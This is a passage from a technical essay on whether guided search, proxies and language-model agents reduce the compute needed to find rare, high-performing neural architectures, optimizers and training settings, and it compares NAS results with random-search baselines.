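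One recent comparison does include guided search, but for the systems built around a language model rather than the model itself. *AutoMem* (2026) describes a search for better memory designs, the programs that decide what an AI agent stores and retrieves. On GAIA, a test for AI assistants, most of ten random designs did worse than no memory at all. The best scored 69.7%, while guided search reached 71.5% after five rounds. Guided search used 55% as many tokens on GAIA and 47% as many on a second test. A reduction of about half at a rarity of one in ten is compatible with almost any exponent, and with so few designs the difference in scores could easily be luck.

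A proper measurement on small language models looks feasible. Lourie and colleagues report that models with 4 million parameters train in under an hour on a single graphics processor. Getting about ten successes at a hit rate of one in 10,000 would take 100,000 random trials, or at most about 11 processor-years. Repeating the search with guided methods at several levels of rarity would take longer, but the total would probably still be less than the 100 years of processing that went into NAS-Bench-101.

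## How much the choice of search space contributes

People choose which designs a search can test, and a good choice can make high-scoring designs common among them before the search begins. AutoML-Zero removed most of these choices, but the early successes that made neural architecture search famous relied on far more of them.

### The first searches and their bills

Zoph and Le (2016), in *Neural Architecture Search with Reinforcement Learning*, trained one neural network, the controller, to write descriptions of others. For each layer of an image classifier, the controller chose the height, width and number of the filters (the small pattern detectors that a layer slides across the image) and which earlier layers to take input from. The search repeated four steps:

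1. The controller makes its choices one at a time, with probabilities that depend on the choices so far.
2. The program builds the network and trains it for 50 epochs.
3. It takes the best validation accuracy from the last five epochs and cubes it to get a reward, R.
4. It subtracts b, a moving average of earlier results, and changes the controller's weights in proportion to

(R − b) × Σ ∇ log P(choice t | earlier choices)

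The sum runs over all the choices in the design, and ∇ log P is the change in weights that makes a choice more likely. All of a design's choices become more likely if it does better than average and less likely if it does worse. Cubing the accuracy exaggerates differences between good designs. Accuracies of 90% and 92% become rewards of 0.729 and 0.779, so a gap of 2 points becomes one of 5. The controller can't learn from a single reward which choices helped, so it needs many designs.

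Zoph and Le's search tried 12,800 designs. Its best network had an error of 3.65% on CIFAR-10, compared with 3.74% for a comparable human design and 3.46% for the best human design. People had done part of the design work. Zoph and Le fixed the positions of two pooling layers, which shrink the image, and made the controller choose layers in groups of three. The resulting network had an error of 4.47%, and reached 3.65% only after they added 40 filters to every layer by hand.

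In *Learning Transferable Architectures for Scalable Image Recognition* (2017), Zoph, Vasudevan and colleagues kept the controller but changed the search space. They had noticed that the best hand-designed networks repeat a small module many times, so they fixed the overall stack and searched only for two modules, or cells. One keeps the image the same size and the other halves its height and width. Each cell has five blocks, and each block applies an operation to each of two inputs and combines the results. The 13 available operations were common in published networks. A network built from the best cells, NASNet, classified 82.7% of ImageNet's test images correctly, 1.2 percentage points more than the best published human design.

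Real and colleagues then ran their evolutionary search in almost the same space and found AmoebaNet. The table gives the cost of one search of each kind.

| Search | Designs trained | Hardware | GPU-days | GPU-hours per design |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zoph and Le | 12,800 | 800 K40 GPUs for 28 days | 22,400 | 42 |
| NASNet | 20,000 | 500 P100 GPUs for 4 days | 2,000 | 2.4 |
| AmoebaNet | 20,000 | 450 K40 GPUs for about 7 days | 3,150 | 3.8 |

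The total GPU time fell by a factor of 7 to 11 from the first search to NASNet and AmoebaNet, even though the later searches trained more designs. Faster chips explain part of the reduction for NASNet but none of it for AmoebaNet, which used the same type of GPU as the first search. Because the later searches looked for a cell, each trial could train a small network for at most half as many epochs, and researchers enlarged the best design afterwards.

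The choice of search method seems to have mattered less. At similar sizes, AmoebaNet had an error of 3.34% on CIFAR-10 and NASNet 3.41%, and their ImageNet accuracies were 82.8% and 82.7%. In five controlled runs of each method, evolution improved faster at first, but the controller ended with similar accuracy. Even random search did fairly well. Zoph and colleagues found that, after short training, its best design was a little over one point less accurate than the controller's, a smaller gap than in the original space. They took this as a sign that the new space was well constructed.

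### Tests against random designs

By 2019, newer methods had cut the compute needed for a search to a few GPU-days, mostly through weight sharing, in which candidate designs reuse one set of trained weights. Many of these methods searched the space introduced with DARTS, which uses gradient descent to adjust a weighting over the design options. Their papers compared them with very weak versions of random search. Li and Talwalkar point out that one paper's comparison used a single random design, and another's used 8 for language and 24 for images.

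Li and Talwalkar gave random search about as much compute as DARTS used. One version trained every design for one epoch, kept the best quarter, trained those four times as long, and so on up to 300 epochs. This let it test more than 700 image classifiers. Another version used weight sharing but chose its designs at random.

| Method | GPU-days | Average error on CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|
| AmoebaNet | 3,150 | 2.55% |
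| NASNet | 2,000 | 2.65% |
| DARTS, repeated by Li and Talwalkar | 10 | 2.78% |
| Random search with weight sharing | 9.7 | 2.85% |
| Random search with early stopping | 9 | 3.03% |
| Earlier random baseline, 24 designs | 4 | 3.29% |

Early stopping alone closed about half the gap between the earlier random baseline and DARTS. Six runs of random search with weight sharing ranged from 2.85% to 3.00%, so its near tie with DARTS was partly luck. On a language task, the same method slightly beat DARTS in one run and lost to it in another. The first two rows come from different search spaces, but they suggest that extra compute helped little, since 200 to 300 times as much came with an improvement of only 0.2 to 0.3 points.

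A stricter test replaces the search with a single random draw. Yu, Sciuto and colleagues (2019), in *Evaluating The Search Phase of Neural Architecture Search*, ran each of four search methods ten times and compared the resulting designs with ten random ones, all fully trained. On CIFAR-10, the random designs averaged 96.48% accuracy, compared with 96.86% for NAO, the best method, and 96.62% for DARTS. One method did worse than random. NAO and ENAS, another of the four, beat the random designs too consistently to be chance, but by less than half a percentage point. On the language task, ENAS and DARTS were indistinguishable from random draws, and NAO was worse.

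Yang, Esperança and Carlucci (2019), in *NAS evaluation is frustratingly hard*, widened the comparison to eight methods and five image datasets. For each combination they ran eight searches, drew eight random designs from the same space, and trained them all in the same way. They then computed

relative improvement = 100 × (search accuracy − random accuracy) / random accuracy

The average improvement of searched designs over random ones ranged from −3.4% to +2.9%. Of the 40 combinations of method and dataset, the searched designs were worse on average in 13 and more than 1% better in only 7. PDARTS was the only method whose designs did better than the random designs on all five datasets.

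Yang and colleagues also trained 214 random designs from the DARTS space. Accuracy on CIFAR-10 ranged from 96.18% to 97.56%, with an average of 97.03%. If the threshold is 96%, all 214 are hits, and we can be 95% confident that the hit rate is above 98%, so no search method can save much over random sampling.

These tests compare averages, though, so they show that decent designs are common but don't show that exceptional ones are. The best of the 214 designs was 2.3 standard deviations above the mean. Guidance might still help a search find designs that good, if it could distinguish them from the others. Training the same design with another random seed changed its accuracy by 0.13 points on average, enough to reorder much of the ranking.

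Poor results could also mean that the methods failed to find better designs in the search space. Yu and colleagues checked this on NAS-Bench-101, where every design's score is available. The best design from ten runs of NAO ranked about 19,500th out of 423,624, and ten random draws have a 38% chance of including one at least as good. ENAS did worse, and ten random draws would beat its best design 93% of the time. When scores from full training replaced the shared-weight scores, both methods found designs in roughly the top 1%. So the random-search results partly reflect how these methods scored designs, and they don't show that guided search is useless.

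### What people had already done

Yu and colleagues concluded that people had narrowed the search spaces until even a randomly chosen design performed well. Yang and colleagues concluded that a random design was almost as good as one found by a search. Li and Talwalkar were more cautious, and called it unclear how much of one leading method's advantage came from its search space. To test which human choices mattered, Yang and colleagues replaced the usual operations in the DARTS space with a deliberately inferior set. Accuracy fell by only 0.18 points, which suggests that the search was choosing among details that hardly mattered. The number of cells in the stack, which people set by hand, made a much larger difference.

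Radosavovic and colleagues compared whole search spaces. They argue that comparing only the best design from each space is misleading, because the result depends on how many designs each team tried. When they drew samples of 100 and 1,000 designs from the same space, the best design came from the larger sample 90% of the time. A researcher who compared only the best designs would wrongly conclude that the two samples came from different spaces, one better than the other.

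"On Network Design Spaces for Visual Recognition" compared five spaces from the architecture-search literature, using about 1,000 random designs from each and correcting for network size. It measured the hit rate, the share of designs with error below a given threshold, at every threshold. The DARTS space was the best, and the older NASNet and AmoebaNet spaces were the worst. At one threshold, the hit rate was 51 percentage points higher in the DARTS space than in the NASNet space. Random search also found good designs faster in the newer spaces, so when a paper introduced a new method and a new space together, gains credited to the method may have come from the space.

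Some of this narrowing used the results of earlier searches. One of the five spaces left out five operations that the NASNet search had not selected, so it benefited from that search's 2,000 GPU-days of computation, which are not counted in its own total. People designed other spaces without using search results. Radosavovic and colleagues built one from ResNeXt, a hand-designed family of networks, by varying its depth, width and a few other settings. It matched the DARTS space when they controlled for the number of parameters, and was slightly worse when they controlled for computation.

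Better training had an even larger effect. Yang and colleagues found a difference of more than 3 points between the simplest and the most elaborate ways of training the same designs, several times the largest gain from search that they saw on CIFAR-10. Radosavovic and colleagues retrained a 110-layer ResNet, a hand-designed network older than any of these searches, with the training settings used for DARTS. Its error fell from 5.91% to 3.65%, matching the result of Zoph and Le's search, which took 22,400 GPU-days. Zoph and Le's network would presumably have improved with those settings too, so the match doesn't show that the two designs are equally good, but it does show that a gain from training can easily be mistaken for a gain from search.

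### The cost that the search bill leaves out

Narrowing a search space raises the hit rate, so the people who narrow it do part of the work of finding a rare design. Suppose one design in a million is good enough in a broad space, and people narrow the space until one in ten is. Random search then needs ten trials on average instead of a million. The 100,000-fold reduction comes entirely from the narrowing, because the search is still random and has an exponent of exactly 1 in the space it was given. Comparing the ten trials with the original rarity would give an exponent of log 10 / log 1,000,000, or about 0.17, which could lead someone to credit the search with the reduction.

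How much work went into narrowing the search space is mostly unknown. Zoph and colleagues mention small preliminary experiments to find a suitable space, but don't say how much compute they used. Yang and colleagues found that the reported figures for all eight methods they tested exclude the time spent tuning each method's own settings. No one has a figure for the years of research that produced residual connections and the other parts these spaces are built from.

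Deliberately narrowing a search space can take little compute. Radosavovic and colleagues estimate that 100 to 1,000 trained designs are enough to compare two spaces, and that training 500 small classifiers takes about 250 GPU-hours, or roughly 10 GPU-days. Their 2020 work used such samples to refine a space step by step. But this method only tests whether an idea for narrowing the space is good, so people still have to come up with the ideas.

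The hidden effort of narrowing the search space therefore weakens the evidence that search can find rare designs in few trials, but it doesn't prove that each one takes 1/p trials. Researchers also learn from results, so human design is itself a guided search, and nobody knows its exponent. If narrowing a space takes the equivalent of H trials and K searches then use that space, each search's full total is H/K plus its own trials. Many searches have used the NASNet space and its descendants, so each one's share of H is small. The first search for a new kind of model has no existing space to reuse, so its total includes all of H.

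### Larger spaces, where search pulls ahead

Defenders of guided search reply that the random-search tests used small datasets and tightly restricted spaces, which left little to find. Bender, Liu and colleagues (2020) tested this claim in *Can weight sharing outperform random architecture search?*, searching three progressively larger spaces for the network that was most accurate on ImageNet while running at a set speed on a phone.

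Their method, TuNAS, keeps a separate set of probabilities for each design choice. At every step, it draws a design, estimates its accuracy with shared weights, subtracts a penalty if the predicted speed is off target, and updates the probabilities with the rule Zoph and Le used. At the end, it takes the most probable option for each choice. For the random baseline, they drew designs that met the speed target to within a millisecond and trained each one separately.

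| Space | Possible designs | Average random design | Best of 50 random | Best of 250 random | TuNAS | Best known design |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Filter numbers fixed in advance | 10²¹ | 74.1% | 75.4% | 75.6% | 76.3% | 76.2% |
| Filter numbers left open | 10²⁸ | 72.1% | 74.6% | 74.8% | 76.4% | 76.2% |
| More options for every layer | 10⁴³ | 71.7% | 74.6% | 74.9% | 76.6% | 76.5% |

TuNAS beat the best of 50 random designs by about 1 point in the smallest space and about 2 points in the others. A search took 8 to 13 hours on 32 TPU cores, while training a single design took 1.7 hours. Training 250 random designs therefore took more than 30 times as much compute as a search, and they still did worse.

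The first two rows show how much one piece of inherited knowledge contributes to accuracy. The number of filters in each layer of the smallest space came, with slight changes, from MnasNet, a network that an earlier search had found by training thousands of candidates from scratch. When Bender and colleagues replaced these numbers with simple doubling rules and searched again, test accuracy fell from 75.0% to 73.5% or 74.0%, depending on the rule. When they made the filter numbers part of the search instead, the average accuracy of random designs fell by 2 points, but accuracy did not fall with TuNAS, which guides the search. Guided search can therefore do some of the narrowing that people or earlier searches would otherwise have to do.

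These results allow a rough estimate of the exponent. Going from 50 to 250 random designs improved the best score by 0.2 to 0.3 points. If each further fivefold increase added 0.3 points, random search would need about 10,000 designs to match TuNAS in the smallest space and more than a million in the next. Good designs would then be over 100 times rarer in the second space, while the search took at most 1.6 times as long, which gives an exponent of about 0.1. This estimate extrapolates far beyond one set of 250 designs, and Bender and colleagues fixed the length of the search in advance instead of stopping when it succeeded. Still, an exponent near 1 would be hard to reconcile with these results. They concern rarity that comes from adding mostly harmful options, and give little evidence about what happens when the required score rises, since TuNAS matched the best known designs but didn't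 clearly beat them.

People also shaped these larger spaces, building all three around successful neural networks designed for phones. TuNAS also benefited from two techniques that Bender and colleagues devised for training the shared weights. Without them, accuracy in the second space was 0.6 points lower. The comparison with the random baseline also combines two advantages of TuNAS, which learned from earlier results and used far less computation to score each design.

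Specialists now attribute much of the success of architecture search to the search space. White and colleagues (2023), in the survey *Insights from 1000 Papers*, call it "perhaps the most essential ingredient". Making more design decisions by hand simplifies the search but can rule out new designs, and specialists agree less about how many to make. *Automated Deep Learning* (2021) reports that some researchers find the requirement to repeat one cell too restrictive, while others find even these spaces too bloated, because the resulting networks have so many internal connections that they run slowly.

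Li and Talwalkar proposed judging a new search method by how many times more compute random search would need to match it, which is a compute multiplier with random search as the reference. When both searches use the same space and training settings, the multiplier separates the method's contribution from that of the space. It can't measure the resources used to design the space, because both searches start with the space already designed.

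## Whether cheap trials can stand in for full training

TuNAS used less compute than training 250 random designs, partly because it scored most designs with a proxy instead of fully training them. Nearly every large search relies on a proxy. Using one reduces the compute per trial, but we can't conclude from that alone that the compute needed to find each good design grows more slowly as good designs get rarer.

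### What a screen can save

Suppose that 100 out of a million candidates are good. Without a proxy, a random searcher needs 10,000 full trials per hit on average. Now suppose that a proxy passes 80% of the good candidates and 1% of the bad ones. If the searcher screens the whole million, 80 good candidates and 9,999 bad ones pass. Finding a good one then takes about 126 full trials, plus 12,500 proxy runs. In general, if the hit rate is p and the proxy passes a share g of the good candidates and a share b of the bad ones,

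full trials per hit = 1 + (b/g) × (1 − p)/p

| Good candidates per million | Full trials per hit without a proxy | Full trials per hit with a proxy | Proxy runs per hit | Total with a proxy, in full trials, if a proxy run costs 1% of one |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 10,000 | 126 | 12,500 | 251 |
| 1 | 1,000,000 | 12,500 | 1,250,000 | 25,000 |

The proxy cuts the number of full trials about 80-fold in both rows. Good candidates are 100 times rarer in the second row, and finding one still takes 100 times as much work. A fixed proxy therefore reduces the work by a constant factor, but the work still grows in proportion to the rarity of good candidates (an exponent of 1).

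If a proxy run uses a fraction c of the compute of a full trial, and the proxy passes a fraction g of good designs and b of bad ones, then screening for rare designs cuts total compute by a factor of about g/(b + c). With g at 80% and b at 1%, the saving is 40-fold when c is 1% but only 7-fold when c is 10%. Once c is well below b, reducing it further saves little, because most of the compute goes to full trials of bad candidates that passed.

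Screening candidates with several proxies, starting with the one that uses the least compute, can work much better than using one. Suppose one candidate in a million is good, a first test uses a ten-thousandth of the compute of a full trial, and a second uses a hundredth. Each test passes 80% of good candidates and 1% of bad ones. Finding one good candidate then takes the compute of about 12,600 full trials with the first test alone and about 470 with both, provided that the two tests make independent errors. If the same bad designs pass both tests, the second doesn't reduce the number of full trials needed.

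Every candidate still has to go through the first test, so making good designs another 100 times rarer multiplies the total compute by 100 again. The searcher could avoid this by starting with a test that uses even less compute, but any test that gives useful information about a network needs some minimum amount. The other way to lower the exponent is to use the proxy scores to guide the choice of candidates, as in evolution. The search then has the exponent of the guided search, for as long as a better proxy score means a better design.

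When qualifying designs become rarer because the searcher sets a higher capability threshold, a stricter screen can help, but only if the proxy can tell excellent designs from very good ones. Proxies tend to be worst at making that distinction, as Klein and Hutter's comparison of short and long training runs showed.

### Stopping training early

One of the simplest proxies is the first part of the training run. Successive halving, the form of early stopping that Li and Talwalkar used, repeatedly keeps the best configurations and trains them for longer. In an example from *Hyperband*, 81 configurations train for 1 epoch, the best 27 for 3 epochs, the best 9 for 9, the best 3 for 27, and the last one for 81. Each round takes 81 epochs in total, so the whole procedure takes 405, compared with 6,561 for training every configuration in full. In general, the largest possible saving is

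R / (⌊log R / log η⌋ + 1)

where R is the length of the longest run divided by that of the shortest, η is the factor by which each round cuts the number of configurations, and the half-brackets mean rounding down. Here R is 81 and η is 3, so the saving is about 16-fold. This limit depends on the length of training and has nothing to do with how rare good configurations are.

Early scores can mislead, and a searcher doesn't know in advance how much to trust them. The Hyperband method therefore runs successive halving several times, from a version that drops most configurations after one epoch to one that trains a few in full. *DEHB* (2021) notes that this makes Hyperband at most a constant factor slower than random search, but that it still draws configurations at random, without using the results of earlier ones.

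In the *Hyperband* experiments, the method was 6 to 70 times faster than random search. The expected limit was about 50 times, but one experiment exceeded it because training time grew with the square of the amount of data, which made trials on less data especially fast. The smallest speedup was on a problem with only three hyperparameters, where random search needed few trials. The speedup can look like a lower exponent because it grows with difficulty, but it stops growing at the limit.

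Early stopping works less well for designs with similar final scores. *Hyperband* shows that two configurations are guaranteed to be in the right order only once each score is within half the gap between their final scores of its own final value. If the distance from the final value is inversely proportional to training time, for example, halving the gap doubles the training needed to separate them. Early stopping also drops designs that start slowly but would finish ahead (short-horizon bias). Some settings should also change with the length of the run or the amount of data. The best maximum depth for a decision tree, for instance, increases with the number of examples, so a test on a small sample favours trees that are too shallow for the full dataset.

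Short trials seem to stand in well for full training on the standard benchmarks. In *Is One Epoch All You Need For Multi-Fidelity Hyperparameter Optimization?*, Egelé, Guyon and colleagues (2023) drew 200 random configurations, trained each for one epoch, and then trained only the best three for the full 100 epochs. This took 500 epochs, compared with 20,000 for training all 200 fully, and ended with a similar error. Successive halving used about four times as many epochs as this method and did no better.

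Egelé and colleagues found that the first epoch separated good configurations from bad ones, and that the order of the good ones settled after about five epochs. They were looking for the best of 200 random configurations, which is usually far from the best of 62,208. Their result therefore supports one-epoch screening for ordinary tuning but is little evidence about rare designs. This may explain why it seems to conflict with Klein and Hutter's finding, even though some of the data came from Klein and Hutter's benchmark. Egelé and colleagues also suspect that the benchmarks are too easy and call for harder ones.

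### Sharing weights, or not training at all

Weight sharing lets a search program use one training run for a whole design space. The program builds a supernet, a large network that contains every option at every position, so that each candidate is a path through it. *Insights from 1000 Papers* describes methods that pick one random path at each training step and update only the weights on that path. The program can then score any candidate by running its path on validation data, without further training. At the end, it trains the chosen design from scratch.

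To choose a path, ENAS alternates between training the shared weights and training a controller, like Zoph and Le's, to propose paths that score well. DARTS instead runs all the options at once, adds up their outputs using a weighting it learns as it runs, and keeps the most heavily weighted options at the end.

The shared weights are a compromise between many designs, so a design may score differently with them than with weights trained for it alone. Also, in DARTS, an option that does well in a mixture may do badly by itself. Inaccurate shared-weight scores were a major reason ENAS and NAO did poorly in Yu and colleagues' tests on NAS-Bench-101.

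The scores that need the least compute involve no training. A program feeds a small batch of data through a network with random weights and measures, for example, how large the gradients are or how differently the network responds to different inputs. The cost c is almost zero, but the saving is no more than g/b, so it depends entirely on how well the score separates good designs from bad ones. These scores also don't measure anything that happens during training. Two configurations that differ only in learning rate have identical networks at the start, so they get the same score even if one of them would fail to train.

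### Tuning a small model for a large one

People who train large language models usually can't afford even a short run of the full model for every candidate, so they test candidates on small models. But the best hyperparameter values change with model size. In an example from *AutoLLMResearch* (Guo, Chawla and colleagues, 2026), the best learning rate was 0.00195 for a model with 268 million parameters and 0.00069 for one with 429 million.

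A learning rate that suits a narrow network can make a wide one overshoot, partly because each unit adds up signals from all the units in the layer before it. With Adam, a common optimizer, each training step changes every weight by roughly the same amount. If these changes push the sum in the same direction, doubling the number of units doubles the change in the sum.

Maximal update parametrization, or muP, keeps the best base learning rate about the same as a network gets wider, so people can find it with a narrow model and copy it to a wide one. With Adam, muP divides the learning rate of the inner layers by the network's width and adjusts the initial weights and the output layer to match. Tuning on the narrow model reduces the compute for each trial by a constant factor, roughly the ratio between the compute needed to train the wide model and the narrow one.

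The correction adjusts for width but doesn't by itself set the right values for a longer training run or a different batch size, and researchers have to check it for new kinds of layer. *Learning Rate Transfer for Hybrid Transformer-SSM Architectures* (2026) tests transfer in models that combine attention, which lets a model compare all parts of a text, with state-space layers, which carry a running summary. One test used a small reproduction of Nvidia's Nemotron-H that kept one dimension at 16 for every width, while the production model uses 128. Even a careful small-scale test can therefore differ from its target in ways that might matter.

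### Do small-scale gains survive?

Copying a learning rate is easier than predicting whether a new architecture's advantage will last as models grow. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson et al., 2025) measures how much less compute a newer design needs to match an older one, and whether the saving depends on scale. It compares transformers, the architecture behind most language models, with LSTMs, an older design that reads text one step at a time. The largest transformer tested had 29 million parameters.

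Most of the improvements to transformers since 2017 each reduced the compute needed by less than a factor of two. A modern transformer and one without these changes improved with compute at almost the same rate, so a small run should give a fair estimate of how much such changes help at larger scales. But the changes have to be tested together. Multiplying the separate savings, including the one from switching from LSTMs to transformers, gives a 21.7-fold gain, while the measured gain was only 7.9-fold.

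The advantage of transformers over LSTMs grew with scale, from 7.9-fold at an easy performance target to 29-fold at a harder one. Gundlach and colleagues estimate by extrapolation that all the changes they considered gave a total gain of about 3,360-fold at 2023 compute budgets, including a 352-fold gain from the move to an early form of transformer. A small-scale test would have greatly understated the transformer's advantage but still shown that it was clearly better.

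Another example is more worrying for anyone who screens with small models. In 2022, researchers revised the rule for dividing training compute between a larger model and more data. Gundlach and colleagues calculate that the new rule is 3.7 times as efficient as the old one at 2023 budgets, but that the two are about equally efficient at the scales where the old rule was developed, so a test at those scales would have shown almost no reason to switch.

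Some designs may be worse than the standard at small scale and better at large scale. Suppose a design needs twice as much compute as the standard in a small test, but its relative efficiency improves tenfold for every thousandfold increase in compute. With a thousand times the test's compute, it would be five times as efficient as the standard, but the screen would already have rejected it. For designs like this, g is close to zero, and screening more candidates doesn't help. Nobody knows how common such designs are, because the historical record consists mostly of ideas that people adopted, usually after testing them on small models.

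The evidence that the largest gains depend on scale is uncertain. *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024) fitted statistical models to published results and found that changes in how quickly models improve with compute contributed very little to progress. Gundlach and colleagues ran controlled experiments, which better separate the effect of a design from that of the compute spent on it, but their figures for 2023 extrapolate far beyond the models they trained. They also say that LSTMs might scale better with more thorough tuning.

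Finding a good design and benefiting from it may both take compute. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) considers an extreme case in which better algorithms increase capability only if there is enough training compute to exploit them. A sudden leap in algorithm quality would then have a limited effect until developers had built up more compute.

### How a search found the Lion optimizer

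In *Symbolic Discovery of Optimization Algorithms*, Chen, Liang and colleagues (2023) used low-compute trials to find an optimizer that was useful at much larger scale. They represented each optimizer as a short program built from a set of 45 mathematical functions and looked for one better than AdamW, a standard version of Adam. They first tested over 2 million random programs on a low-compute task, and the best was much worse than AdamW. This implies, with 95% confidence, that fewer than about one in 670,000 random programs would match AdamW on that task.

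Chen and colleagues then used the same kind of evolution as Real and colleagues, but filled the initial population with copies of AdamW. Each new program went through three steps:

1. The search creates it by changing, adding or deleting one statement in an existing program.
2. The search analyses it without running it, to reject it if it is invalid and to recognize whether it is equivalent to a program already tested. By the end of a search, this avoided about nine out of ten evaluations.
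3. If it is valid and new, the search uses it to train a small network, which takes less than 20 minutes on one TPU chip, and records the validation score.

A search generated 200,000 to 300,000 programs but had to evaluate only 20,000 to 30,000. Five searches and a further round starting from the best result took about 3,000 TPU-days in total. Evolution clearly beat both random search and a search that only tuned AdamW's constants, even though each had four times as much compute. This comparison doesn't give a cost exponent, because evolution started from AdamW, which already met the threshold that the random programs failed to reach.

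The main difficulty was that the final training tasks could be more than 10,000 times larger than the small tasks used in the search. As a search went on, its programs often kept improving on the small task while getting worse on a task about 500 times larger. This decline began 15% of the way through one search and 90% of the way through another. Across 50 searches, the later it began, the better the resulting optimizers tended to work at larger scale.

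Chen and colleagues dealt with this by testing promising programs on progressively larger tasks. A program that beat the baseline on a task 10 times larger than the original moved on to one 100 times larger, and so on. The screening example used the same kind of series of proxies, but with random candidates instead of a guided search. They also removed statements that made little difference, partly by hand, because they expected simpler programs to work on a wider range of tasks. The result was Lion, which keeps a running average of past gradients and uses only the sign of each component to decide which way to move a weight.

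Lion kept its advantage at larger scale in some cases. It raised the accuracy of one image classifier on ImageNet from 75.5% to 77.4%, though the gain was only 0.65 points when training also used strong data augmentation, which alters the images at random. On two smaller collections of text, it matched the quality of AdamW with as little as half the compute. But on a collection of 1.6 trillion tokens, models of 1.1 to 7.5 billion parameters trained with Lion predicted text no better than those trained with Adafactor, another standard optimizer, although the Lion models did slightly better on other language tasks. So for someone who wanted only better text prediction from large models, Lion would be a bad candidate even though it passed every stage of the screen.

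### Starting from a trained model

A more recent approach modifies a large trained model instead of using small ones. In *Puzzle*, Bercovich, Ronen and colleagues (2024) started with Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct, which has 80 layers, and looked for a version that ran faster with little loss of accuracy. They allowed 6 options for the attention part of each layer and 9 for the feed-forward part, which processes each token separately. That gives 54 combinations per layer and about 10¹³⁸ possible networks.

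The researchers trained each replacement part separately to imitate the original, so there were at most (6 + 9) × 80 = 1,200 parts to train. They then put one replacement at a time into the original model and measured how much its predictions changed. They estimated the damage to a complete design by adding up these measurements for its parts. In seconds, a standard optimization program can find a combination that has a very low sum and stays within limits on memory and speed. Finally, they trained the chosen network as a whole to imitate the original.

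The process used fewer than 50 billion training tokens, compared with over 15 trillion for the original model. The new model kept 98.4% of the original's accuracy on average and generated text 2.17 times as fast.

This proxy reduces the number of trials as well as the compute each one takes. Adding a layer multiplies the number of possible networks by 54 but requires only 15 more parts to train and test. If the damage from different replacements simply added up, the compute needed for the search would grow roughly with the logarithm of the number of possible networks, as in the 20-bit string example. But it doesn't add up exactly, because each part learned from the original model's signals and may receive different ones after other parts have changed. Bercovich and colleagues rely on the final training to repair this, and it raised the average score on two benchmarks from 82.6 to 85.1, close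 to the original model's 85.5. That shows the chosen design was good, but not how close it came to the best of the 10¹³⁸ possible designs.

Gu, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Jet-Nemotron*, used a trained model to look for better kinds of attention. Standard attention is slow on long texts because the computation it needs grows with the square of the length. Linear attention needs much less computation but is usually less accurate. The researchers kept the trained model's feed-forward weights fixed and searched in four steps. First, they trained a supernet to find which layers most needed standard attention. Then they compared existing types of linear attention for the other layers, designed a new type by adding a component to the best of these, and tuned its dimensions for speed on the target hardware.

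The 2-billion-parameter model scored 39.0% on MMLU-Pro, a test of knowledge and reasoning, compared with 37.8% for Qwen3-1.7B-Base, and generated text 47 times as fast with long inputs. It was slightly worse at retrieving information from text. The final model was trained on 400 billion tokens, so the approach takes little compute only by comparison with training a leading model from scratch.

Gu and colleagues acknowledge that designs found in this way may not be the best ones to train from scratch, but argue that the method is still a good filter because a design that fails in a converted model is unlikely to succeed in full training. This is a claim about g, and there is reason to doubt it for unusual designs. The fixed weights were trained alongside standard attention, so the test probably favours replacements that behave similarly. An architecture that needs very different feed-forward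 weights could fail the test but still be excellent when fully trained.

Newer methods make this kind of search more thorough or reduce the compute it needs. *DASH* (2026) uses gradient descent to choose the type of attention for each layer, which takes minutes on one GPU, and reports better retrieval from long texts than the released Jet-Nemotron models. *Super Apriel* (2026) fits a statistical model to the scores of different arrangements and uses it to search every arrangement within a resource limit, whereas Jet-Nemotron's search covered only a small subset. It also examines whether rankings at one stage of training predict those at the next. A search of this kind is only reliable before training is complete if they do.

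### Learning how results change with scale

All of these methods need a rule for predicting high-compute results from low-compute ones, even if they just assume that the best small design is also the best large one. Guo and colleagues trained language models to make this prediction themselves. They collected results from more than a million GPU-hours of experiments on architecture, pretraining settings, reinforcement learning settings and the mixture of training data. Their agent, based on a 4-billion-parameter model, practised on low-compute experiments by proposing configurations and looking up the recorded scores. It then had one to five trials to configure higher-compute experiments, with models of up to 7 billion parameters.

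Each method's score was its regret, the gap between its best configuration and the best known one, scaled so that the worst known configuration has a regret of 1. The trained agent averaged 0.035, and the same model without training averaged 0.247. The trained agent also did better than reusing the best settings from the cheaper experiments, which suggests that it had learned something about how the best settings change with scale.

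The agent may have learned something quite simple, though. In one example, it had seen that the middle of three network widths worked well in small models, so it chose the middle of three larger widths for the bigger models. That rule is sensible for ordinary tuning, but it would be little help in finding a design that is good because it breaks the usual pattern. The best configurations in these tables are also unlikely to be very rare, since most came from grids of standard settings.

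Guo and colleagues estimate that their approach would use 3.6 times less GPU time across 30 tasks than starting from scratch on each one, including the time spent on low-compute experiments. They had far fewer than 30 tasks, so they extrapolated from the average GPU time per task. With only a few tasks to configure, the low-compute experiments might use more GPU time than they save.

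## Language models searching for architectures and training settings

Guo and colleagues trained an agent that chose settings from tables of recorded results. In other recent searches, language models wrote new architectures as code, and two of these searches trained more than a thousand designs each.

### ASI-ARCH and its 105 architectures

Xu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Neural Architecture Discovery via Autonomous Evolution*, describe ASI-ARCH, a system that looked for better forms of linear attention. It started from DeltaNet, a linear-attention design by human researchers, and used OpenAI's o3 and GPT-4.1 models. Each experiment has five steps:

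1. The system picks one of the ten best designs so far as the parent, and four of the next forty as further examples.
2. A language model reads their results, along with relevant notes from about 100 papers on linear attention, and writes the code for a new design.
3. Automated checks and further model calls reject designs that contain errors or closely resemble earlier ones.
4. The system trains the design as a small model on a billion tokens. If the code crashes, a language model reads the error log and tries to fix it.
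5. A language model compares the result with those of related designs and stores its conclusions for later rounds.

A design's score gave equal weight to its training loss, its benchmark results and a language model's assessment of it. Designs that scored well went on to larger tests.

| Stage | Parameters | Designs tested | Designs that passed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exploration | 20 million | 1,773 | 1,350 beat DeltaNet |
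| Verification | 340 million | About 150 | 105 called state of the art |
| Final comparison | 1.3 billion | 5 | 5 beat DeltaNet on average, 4 beat Mamba2 |

Exploration took about 10,000 GPU-hours, or 5.6 per design. The whole project took about 20,000 GPU-hours, or roughly 190 for each of the 105.

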